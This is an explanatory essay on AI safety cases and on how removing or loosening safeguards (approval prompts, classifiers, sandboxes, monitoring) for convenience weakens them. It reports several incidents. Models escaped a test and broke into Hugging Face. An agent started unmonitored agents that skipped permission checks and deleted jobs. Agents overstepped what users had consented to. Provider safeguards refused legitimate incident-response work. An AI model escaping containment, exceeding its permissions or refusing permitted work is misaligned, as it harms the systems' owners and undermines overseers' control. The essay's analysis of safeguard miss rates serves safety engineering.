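# Keeping safety cases valid when safeguards are removed for convenience

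## What a safety case is and what each safeguard adds to it

A safety case is a reasoned and organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft have written safety cases for decades, usually before a decision to build, license or run something, and since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting them to artificial intelligence. Most safety cases depend on safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a relief valve on a boiler or a filter on a language model's output. Safeguards also take time, cost money and get in people's way, so people switch them off, loosen them, exempt someone from them or replace them with something weaker. Each of these changes is a removal, after which the safety case no longer quite describes the system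 in use.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is about outcomes. The developer has to explain why its test results and the good practices it followed show that the system is safe enough, so a list of those results or practices does not qualify by itself. Reviewers start from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

In a safety case, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results, measurements or simulations. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines all three in roughly these terms. An assumption is a statement that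 the writers deliberately leave without support, and the context sets the limits within which a claim holds.

Engineers often draw all this as a tree. A widely used way of doing so is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The reference for the notation is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN a claim is a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals under it. A "solution", in a circle, points to an item of evidence. Assumptions go in ovals marked A, and ovals marked J hold justifications, which give the reason for a choice. A small tree for a household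 gas boiler might look like this:

```
G1  The boiler is acceptably safe to run in a family home
 |    C1 (context)  Fitted to the maker's instructions, serviced yearly
 |
 +-- S1 (strategy)  Argue over each hazard in turn
      |    A1 (assumption)  There are no other credible hazards
      |
      +-- G2  Unburnt gas cannot build up
      |    +-- Sn1 (solution)  Test report on the flame-failure valve
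      |
      +-- G3  Carbon monoxide cannot reach the rooms
           +-- Sn2 (solution)  Flue measurements
```

Two rules of the notation matter once someone starts removing safeguards. First, G2 and G3 support G1 jointly, which means the two are claimed to be enough together, with no claim about how much support either gives alone. If the flame-failure valve is removed, G1 is therefore unsupported, not half established, until someone supplies a new argument. Second, context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they attach, so skipping the yearly service puts the whole tree in doubt. Drawing the tree sets out the reasoning so that a reader can challenge it, but, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out, it proves nothing by itself.

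### From oil platforms to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, but the best-known step in their adoption followed the fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, in which 167 people died. Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every installation, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). The public inquiry, which produced the Cullen Report, recommended that operators instead identify the hazards of their own platforms and demonstrate that they could control them. Regulations to that effect came into force on 31 May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation on the UK continental shelf without a safety case accepted by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It is hard to tell whether the cases themselves made platforms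 safer. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported a substantial fall in risk, but only nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others named the Cullen Report. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is still little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

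The first detailed proposals for advanced AI safety cases appeared in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments developers can make into four kinds. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even unmonitored. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause a catastrophe but would not, and a deference argument relies on the word of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move through the list in this order as models grew stronger. Removing the same safeguard can therefore do far more damage to the case for a stronger model, because a control argument depends almost entirely on safeguards, while an inability argument holds without them.

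By 2026, specialists in the older practice were objecting to how AI researchers had borrowed it. Feakins and colleagues at York argue that an established safety case starts from a list of hazards and develops with the system from first design to decommissioning. They say AI safety cases tend to be written at the end and show only that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engines, they point out, are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights without a crash would never be enough to establish that. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a similar point about a published argument that a model is incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), noting that safety engineers would normally have listed the hazards first. The paper concludes that the complete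 case fixed this by adding a breakdown of risk pathways and the corresponding controls.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, argue that classical safety cases suit systems with a full specification and known ways of failing, whose configuration stays frozen after certification. Developers keep retraining AI models and connecting them to new tools, and a supplier may change a model without telling the company that built a product on it. Evidence from before the change may no longer apply. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, takes a position somewhere between these views. The guidelines in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that is hard to reach with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

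The two sides disagree less about removals than it seems, since both want the argument updated when the system changes. Feakins and colleagues do seem to have the stronger position on one point. A case that starts from hazards, unlike one that rests on good test results, records which danger each safeguard was there to control, so whoever removes a safeguard knows which danger to reassess. Silent changes by a supplier are a serious worry, but less so for removals, because somebody inside the company has usually decided on those.

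### A coding agent with five safeguards

Take a company that gives its engineers a coding agent, a language model that writes code, runs it and acts on the results with little supervision. Five safeguards surround it:

- Refusal training has taught the model to decline harmful work.
- A classifier, which is a second model, checks every command that the agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones.
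- A sandbox, a sealed-off environment, keeps whatever the agent runs away from the company's live systems and the open internet.
- Human approval means that an engineer must agree before any command on a list of risky ones can run.
- Log review means that staff later read through records of what the agent did.

This set of safeguards is close to what a large developer uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

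The top claim of the company's safety case could read: *over a six-month deployment, the probability that the agent seriously damages any computer system, inside or outside the company, is below 0.1%.* Clymer and colleagues also use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold, but for catastrophes. The context specifies the model version, the engineers who may use the agent, the code it may touch and the settings of all five safeguards. One assumption is that the engineers are not trying to cause damage. Each safeguard supports a sub-claim. The figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

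| Safeguard | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model proposes at most 20 dangerous commands in six months | Tests with harmful and tempting tasks |
| Classifier | It misses at most 1 dangerous command in 100 | Trial on commands that experts had labelled |
| Sandbox | At most 1 dangerous command in 1,000 has effects outside it | Break-out attempts by a test team |
| Human approval | Engineers turn down 9 in 10 of the dangerous commands put to them | Exercises with planted commands |
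| Log review | The rates above still hold in daily use | Weekly samples of the logs |

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes a command that would wipe a shared backup. Refusal training won't help, because the request was innocent. The classifier will probably block the command. If the classifier misses it, the engineer may notice the word "backup" and decline. If the engineer approves it anyway, the sandbox should have no connection to the real backup, and the log will record the attempt.

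To reach the top claim, the company multiplies the number of dangerous commands by the miss rate of each safeguard. If there are 20 dangerous commands, 1 in 100 gets past the classifier, and 1 in 1,000 of those gets out of the sandbox, the expected number of accidents is 0.0002. That is a probability of about 0.02%, a fifth of the limit. The company is assuming that the safeguards miss independently of each other, and a GSN diagram would need a separate oval for that assumption.

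### Three roles for a safeguard

Human approval has a row in the table but is not part of that multiplication. The company reached its target without it. The argument relies on the classifier and the sandbox, and approval is extra margin. A safeguard can also provide evidence for something else. This is the main role of log review, which happens too late to stop a command. A safeguard's role depends on how the argument uses it, and the same safeguard may well have more than one.

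If the company turns off approval prompts because the engineers are tired of them, the effect on the safety case depends on the role that approval had in it.

With the figures in the table, engineers' approval was extra margin that the calculation did not count, so removing it leaves the calculated risk at 0.02% and the top claim still stands. But the real risk has risen. Engineers were stopping nine in ten of the dangerous commands that reached them, so the true figure was nearer 0.002% and is now ten times that. The company has also lost its margin for being wrong about the sandbox, and people do get numbers like "1 in 1,000" wrong. In some industries, keeping the calculated risk under a threshold would not be enough. British offshore law requires operators to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. As Feakins and colleagues explain this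 standard, whoever owns the risk may stop reducing it only once the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. An operator who dropped an effective safeguard that took little effort, because the total risk was still under some threshold, would have trouble meeting that test.

If the sandbox instead lets out 1 dangerous command in 100, the safety case depends on the engineers' approval. The classifier and the sandbox together leave a risk of 0.2%, twice the limit, and only the engineers' refusals bring it down to 0.02%. Turning off the approval prompts would then make the top claim false by the company's own figures. On paper this is the worst of the outcomes, but it is in one respect the easiest to deal with, because anyone who redoes the calculation will see that the claim is false.

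People overlook that the prompts also provide evidence for the safety case. Every dangerous command an engineer refuses is one the classifier missed, so the refusals give the company a running check on the figure of 1 in 100. Without the prompts, that figure rests on a trial that gets older every week. Suppose the engineers move to a new programming language and the classifier starts to miss 1 dangerous command in 10. With the original sandbox, the risk is then 0.2%, which is over the limit, but the safety case still uses the old figure. Log review might catch the change, if the company hasn't cut that back too.

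In 2026, OpenAI staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The evaluations before deployment had not caught these failures, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. If nobody had been watching that use, the company would presumably have kept relying on the old evaluations as evidence.

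### One configuration at a time

Even removing a safeguard that only added margin takes the company outside its safety case in one sense, because the context listed five safeguards and the agent now has four. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, a safety case must state the scope in which it is valid, such as a particular deployment "with specific safety measures in place". Their sketch of a case for a current AI system includes the safeguards in the system's specification and the safeguards' effectiveness among the assumptions. The sketched case expires if the model's capabilities improve by more than a fixed amount, and the developer must then write a new one. Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers a set deployment window, and extending the window calls for a reassessment.

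The same model can therefore have a sound safety case in one setting and none in another. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, notes that research settings differ from those in which customers use released models, and that a model still in development may not have finished its safety training. A case for the released version, with refusal training as its first row, would not cover the unfinished model even if every other safeguard were identical. Similarly, if the company exempts its ten most senior engineers from the approval prompts, it is running two configurations and has a safety case for only one of them. The second may also be safe, but someone has to make the argument for it, and there are methods for doing this by updating the existing case instead of starting again.

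## Ways of removing a safeguard, and the argument for doing it

The company with the coding agent could turn off its approval prompts for everybody, exempt the senior engineers, ask only about deletions, or let a second model give the approvals. Each of these removes a safeguard, but they affect the safety case differently, and some are much easier to overlook than others.

### Six forms of removal

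The simplest way to remove a safeguard is to switch it off. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. A user can turn off all these approval prompts with one setting, called "dangerously-skip-permissions". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

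Raising a threshold is less visible, because the classifier keeps running and a diagram of the safeguards looks the same as before. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms (harmless requests that are blocked) and more misses. The nearest public example is in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In a public challenge, 339 people got a first answer about chemical weapons past an early classifier, but only four got answers to all eight questions. The classifier Anthropic later deployed was smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, and the company warned that it might be less robust than the challenge results suggested. In automated tests on a set of known attacks, though, the new classifier blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for an earlier one.

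Developers also exempt users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, but has looser safeguards and is open only to approved organisations. Security teams apply through one programme and life scientists through another, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends both to a newer model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions similar access and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers. The safety case for exempt users depends on the vetting and on nobody stealing an approved customer's access key. Anthropic's policy, as described in its 2025 report, therefore requires the company to show that other controls give equivalent assurance.

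A developer can also exempt customers from a safeguard before its replacement is ready. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1, it announced a replacement in which business customers store the data themselves. Until that system is available, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention.

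Narrowing coverage means the safeguard no longer applies to some kinds of request. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search software for vulnerabilities, which the safeguards on its predecessor, Fable 5, often blocked, but it is still not allowed to write code to exploit them. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session as a result of this and other changes. Some of that reduction comes from a classifier that is better at recognising harmless requests, which doesn't reduce safety. The rest comes from allowing requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose, and only this part needs a new argument in the safety case.

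A developer can also replace a person with an automatic check, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's approval prompts.

Finally, a company may protect the public version of a model but leave the safeguard out of internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring of its own research concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was not running on a model that escaped from a test because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI sees a wider pattern of models running inside AI companies before "internal safeguards" are in place (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We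 can't trust them completely'*). Somebody has usually decided to remove a safeguard, but in this case the safeguard never reached the internal system, so there may be no decision to look up afterwards.

### Approval prompts replaced by an automatic reviewer

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier replaces the person who approves commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users accepted 93% of the prompts anyway, and that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve.

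Tools that only read files skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes through up to two stages. The first stage makes a fast yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the human to step in, or ends the session if no human is available.

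Anthropic measured what each stage contributes:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage itself loosens the safeguard for convenience. With the first stage alone, auto mode would block about one harmless action in 12, which few engineers would put up with. Adding the second stage nearly eliminates these interruptions but roughly triples the number of actions auto mode wrongly allows.

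The 17% figure is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic looked at, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

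Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had bypassed the prompts, and arguably a step back for those who read every one carefully. In August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers, Anthropic published evidence that careful readers are rare. By then users were approving 97% of prompts. The company had also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session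 to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no stake in the code, and an engineer whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, engineers would have to be more than six times as alert as these testers to match the classifier. Data from real use also support auto mode, though more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people choose their own mode, and the difference could arise simply because they keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

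The example company assumed that its engineers rejected nine in ten dangerous commands. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the risk with the leakier sandbox was about 0.17% rather than 0.02%, well over the 0.1% limit even with the prompts switched on. An automatic reviewer that missed 17% of dangerous commands would reduce the risk to about 0.03%, provided it didn't miss the same ones as the company's first classifier.

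A middle option between prompting for everything and not prompting at all is to ask less often, about bigger things. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual commands but 39% of plans. Plans are probably wrong more often than single commands, but people do seem to read them. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions.

### What safeguards cost

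The clearest figure is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the work it covers, with large variation between workloads. OpenAI will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic likewise stopped charging most subscribers for the auto-mode classifier in August 2026. When the developer pays for a safeguard, users have one less reason to switch it off, but the developer has a financial reason to do so.

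Delay is harder to quantify. Anthropic lets file edits skip the auto-mode classifier partly to avoid the wait, but doesn't say how long each check takes. Keeping delays short also limits how good a safeguard can be. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says classifiers that examine conversations afterwards can outperform those that work in real time, because they have more time and computing power.

Safeguards also block harmless requests. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists were affected far more than that average suggests because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model. Fixing a weakness in a safeguard can make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company trained in June after Amazon researchers found a way around the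 cyber safeguards. The classifier stopped their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Safeguards burden the developers' own research mainly by delaying it. After its models broke out of a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI later explained that it held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". For ordinary programmers, Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The people who adopted auto mode early may have been more productive to begin with, so removing the prompts probably accounts for only part of that difference.

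### When a safeguard gets in the way of safety

Besides costing money and trying people's patience, a safeguard can make them less safe. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security staff, who did not yet know who the attacker was, had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. They sent the material to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and with it they did in hours what would usually take days.

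*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable. If so, at least the Fable refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, because Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should let through.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, sees a risk that constraints meant to make people safer are having the opposite effect. The restrictions held back the defenders, while anyone can use open-weight models that have few or none. But Hugging Face says explicitly that its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

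The refusals did limited damage because Hugging Face had the staff, the hardware and a good substitute. A small firm might have had none of these. A safety case for a hosted model should therefore count false alarms, as well as misses, as a possible source of harm. But removing the safeguard for everyone would have been broader than necessary, since an exemption for known defenders would have solved this problem. OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after Hugging Face's staff had already done much of the analysis without it.

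### The argument for removal

The case for removing a safeguard usually goes something like this:

1. Keeping the safeguard costs something that matters.
2. The other safeguards are enough without it.
3. If that turns out to be wrong, we can put the safeguard back.
4. A real saving at a small and reversible risk is worth having, so it is better overall to remove the safeguard.

Safeguards burden users, but the burden often comes from a poor version of the safeguard, which could be improved instead of removed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company reduced biology-related interruptions on Fable 5 by about 85% without dropping the classifier. It took advice from experts, rewrote the rules in detail and retrained the classifier, which still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. This took several weeks, during which legitimate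 users still faced the interruptions. That delay could justify removing a safeguard at most until the improved version is ready.

The claim that the other safeguards are enough is usually the weakest part of the argument. People tend to support it with evidence from when the removed safeguard was still working, so a sandbox that has never leaked may have had very little to contain. Defenders of the removal can reply that the claim is testable. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attack the classifier that was to replace the prompts. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. This reply is good only if somebody has run such a test on the safeguards that will remain.

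Restoring a safeguard can be quick. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it could train a classifier against a new attack in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, though deployment might take days. But restoring a safeguard can't undo a code leak, and if a customer has used Fable 5.1 without data retention, turning retention back on won't recover the earlier traffic. A removal is usefully reversible only if somebody notices the problem and restores the safeguard before serious harm happens. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. That may be fast enough for an agent that gradually goes astray, but an agent can wipe a backup in seconds, and there will be no alert if the company has removed the monitoring.

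Habit makes removals last longer than planned. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A developer can undo some of this centrally, and auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

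Even granting all this, someone could still deny that the removal is better overall. The people who save time are often not the ones who bear the risk, as was the case with Hugging Face. Removals that are acceptable individually can also exceed the risk limit when combined. With its original sandbox, the example company can drop the approval prompts and have a risk of 0.02%. If it instead keeps the prompts and loosens the classifier until it misses 1 dangerous command in 10, the risk is also 0.02%, because engineers still refuse nine in ten dangerous commands. A manager who compares each change with the original safety case will accept both, but together they bring the risk to 0.2%, twice the limit.

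Defenders of removal can answer that a manager should compare each change with the system as it currently is, and that the burden of tedious safeguards adds up too. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether. This reply is strong because removing a safeguard should be compared with what people will actually do if it stays. It would not satisfy every regulator, since a modest net benefit from removal would not meet the British offshore test of gross disproportion.

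The published evidence supports the argument for removing routine approval prompts, mainly because Anthropic measured both the old safeguard and its replacement. The argument is much weaker when the only evidence that the remaining safeguards are enough is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Convenience and measurement

Removing a safeguard for convenience may still be the right decision. Whatever the motive, the safety of a removal depends on how well the remaining safeguards work. Auto mode was introduced largely because the prompts annoyed people, and it has probably lowered the risk for most users. But people who stand to gain from a removal are easily satisfied with thin evidence for it, so a reviewer who knows of such a motive should check their figures more closely.

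Removing a safeguard to measure something is different from removing it for convenience. To find out the most a model could do in a cyberattack, a developer has to test it without the classifiers that would stop it, or the result will partly reflect the classifiers. OpenAI gives this reason for leaving them off in the test that ended at Hugging Face, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities with the cyber safeguards off. A faster or cheaper classifier would not have changed either decision, but it can eliminate the whole reason for removing a safeguard for convenience. Anthropic left the safeguards on for its general benchmarks of Fable 5.1, which is the right choice for showing customers what they will get.

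The need to measure a model justifies removing only the safeguards that would change the result, such as refusal training or a classifier that blocks commands. Monitoring that records what the model does and alerts staff hardly affects its score, so leaving it out needs a separate reason. Even when the test is justified, a model with weakened refusals and instructions to attack something will put more strain on its sandbox than the same model in ordinary use, so the safety case for the test needs stronger evidence that the sandbox will hold.

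## How safeguards depend on one another

The example company calculated a risk of 0.02% by multiplying the miss rates of its classifier and its sandbox. Multiplying is correct only if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous inputs and their misses are unrelated, 0.01% of dangerous inputs will get past both. If they miss exactly the same inputs, 1% will get past both, the same share as with only one safeguard.

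If the company doesn't know how the misses are related, it can say only that both safeguards together miss no more often than the better one alone. The sandbox lets out 1 dangerous command in 1,000, so 20 dangerous commands would cause an expected 0.02 accidents, a risk of about 2%. The classifier's whole contribution to the calculation, a factor of 100, therefore depends on an assumption for which the company has no evidence.

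### Why separate teams don't produce independent misses

Two safeguards do not necessarily fail independently, even if separate teams build them without talking to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, which studies systems where several teams write programs to one specification and the programs vote on each output. Engineers had long multiplied the failure rates of hardware parts to estimate how often they would fail together, since those parts mostly wear out separately. But software fails because of design mistakes, and many designers make mistakes on the same inputs.

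Their derivation works just as well for two classifiers:

1. Inputs arrive at random, and input x has probability Q(x). The difficulty of x, written θ(x), is the share of all the classifiers that teams might build for the job that would miss x.
2. Pick one of those classifiers at random. Its chance of missing a random input is the average difficulty, p = Σ Q(x) θ(x).
3. Pick two of them separately. On any given input x, neither team's work affects the other's, so both classifiers miss it with probability θ(x)².
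4. Average over the inputs. The chance that both miss is Σ Q(x) θ(x)², the mean of the squared difficulty. The mean of a square always equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the chance that both miss is p² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, so the joint miss rate is at least p². It equals p² only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's central idea as the recognition that difficulty varies.

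Suppose that 10% of dangerous inputs have a difficulty of 0.1, meaning each classifier misses them 10% of the time, and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Each classifier then misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous inputs. Two classifiers both miss 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. This is because any input that one classifier misses must be a hard one, which the other has a 10% chance of missing too. A third classifier lowers the joint miss rate to 0.01%, so each added classifier reduces misses by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 100 under independence.

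An error of this size can decide whether a system meets its target. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of such models, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Two systems that each fail on 1% of demands would meet that target if their failures were independent, but with the difficulties just described they would fail together ten times too often.

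The formula gives an average over all the pairs teams might have built, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that both safeguards are of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to designs with different difficulty functions, for which the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of the difficulties. If each safeguard is strong where the other is weak, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then misses less than it would if the safeguards failed independently.

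Some dangerous commands could be hard for both a classifier and a sandbox, even though the two work very differently, so the covariance between their failures may not be near zero. For example, a command that installs a package from an approved repository resembles routine work, so the classifier may miss it, and the sandbox has to allow the connection because engineers need it. Suppose a tenth of dangerous commands are like this, the classifier misses 1 in 10 of these, the sandbox lets out 1 in 100 of these, and neither ever fails on the rest. Both overall miss rates still match the company's figures, but 1 dangerous command in 10,000 gets past both safeguards, which makes the risk 0.2%, twice the limit.

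### Programs and models that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simple system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

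Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and found that programs could fail together even when the students had made different mistakes. They traced these joint failures partly to special cases in the inputs and to parts of the problem that many programmers found difficult. They didn't expect minor changes, such as using different programming languages, to reduce joint failures much.

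The redundancy still helped. Averaged over all possible trios of the programs, a majority vote failed about 19 times less often than a single program, though the improvement would have been several hundredfold if the programs' failures had been independent. On some tasks, failures are close to independent. In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen measured difficulty across more than six thousand programs written to one specification. The task was fairly simple and its difficulty varied little between inputs, so running several versions would have helped almost as much as multiplying their failure probabilities suggests.

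Language models from competing companies often make the same mistakes, as the 27 programs did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on public leaderboards, in one analysis of 349 models and another of 71, and found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was apparently built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, even though, according to the paper, they have no known public connection.

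More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, since two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. If the effect is real, replacing an old classifier with a more accurate one can lower the classifier's miss rate but make its remaining misses overlap more with those of the other models around it.

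Recent measurements of language models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, because adding voters only makes a wrong result more certain on questions that most of the models get wrong. For safeguards, one catch is usually enough, so the share of questions that every model got wrong is more relevant. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, leaving 1.6% that all 15 got wrong. With independent errors, that share would have been about 0.003% even if each model had been wrong half the time.

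For a safeguard that only allows or blocks, it matters how often two models are both wrong, but not how often they choose the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines these two quantities in one score. It samples five answers from each of two models to a hard science question and compares all 25 pairings. The score is the share of pairings with at least one wrong answer in which both answers are wrong and identical. If 10 pairings contain a wrong answer and 4 of those contain the same wrong answer twice, the score is 0.4.

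Anthropic's study, which planted dangerous commands in the sessions of 1,053 testers, gives more direct evidence about whether a person and a classifier miss the same dangers. The published figures imply that auto mode missed about 116 of the commands, and that testers refused six of those, or 5%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, so they were about a third as likely to refuse a command when the classifier had missed it. If the misses had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

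Because of this overlap, a system with both safeguards is weaker than the multiplication suggests. Removing the approval prompts is also less harmful, because the engineers were contributing less than anyone thought.

### Six kinds of dependency

Overlapping misses are one kind of dependency. More generally, one safeguard depends on another when changing or losing the second affects how well the first works or what people know about it. It helps to distinguish the main kinds of dependency because each needs its own check.

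Several safeguards may rely on the same setting, login system or log server, and if that shared part fails, they all fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an example at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions caused it to start further agents that skipped permission checks and ran without monitoring. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

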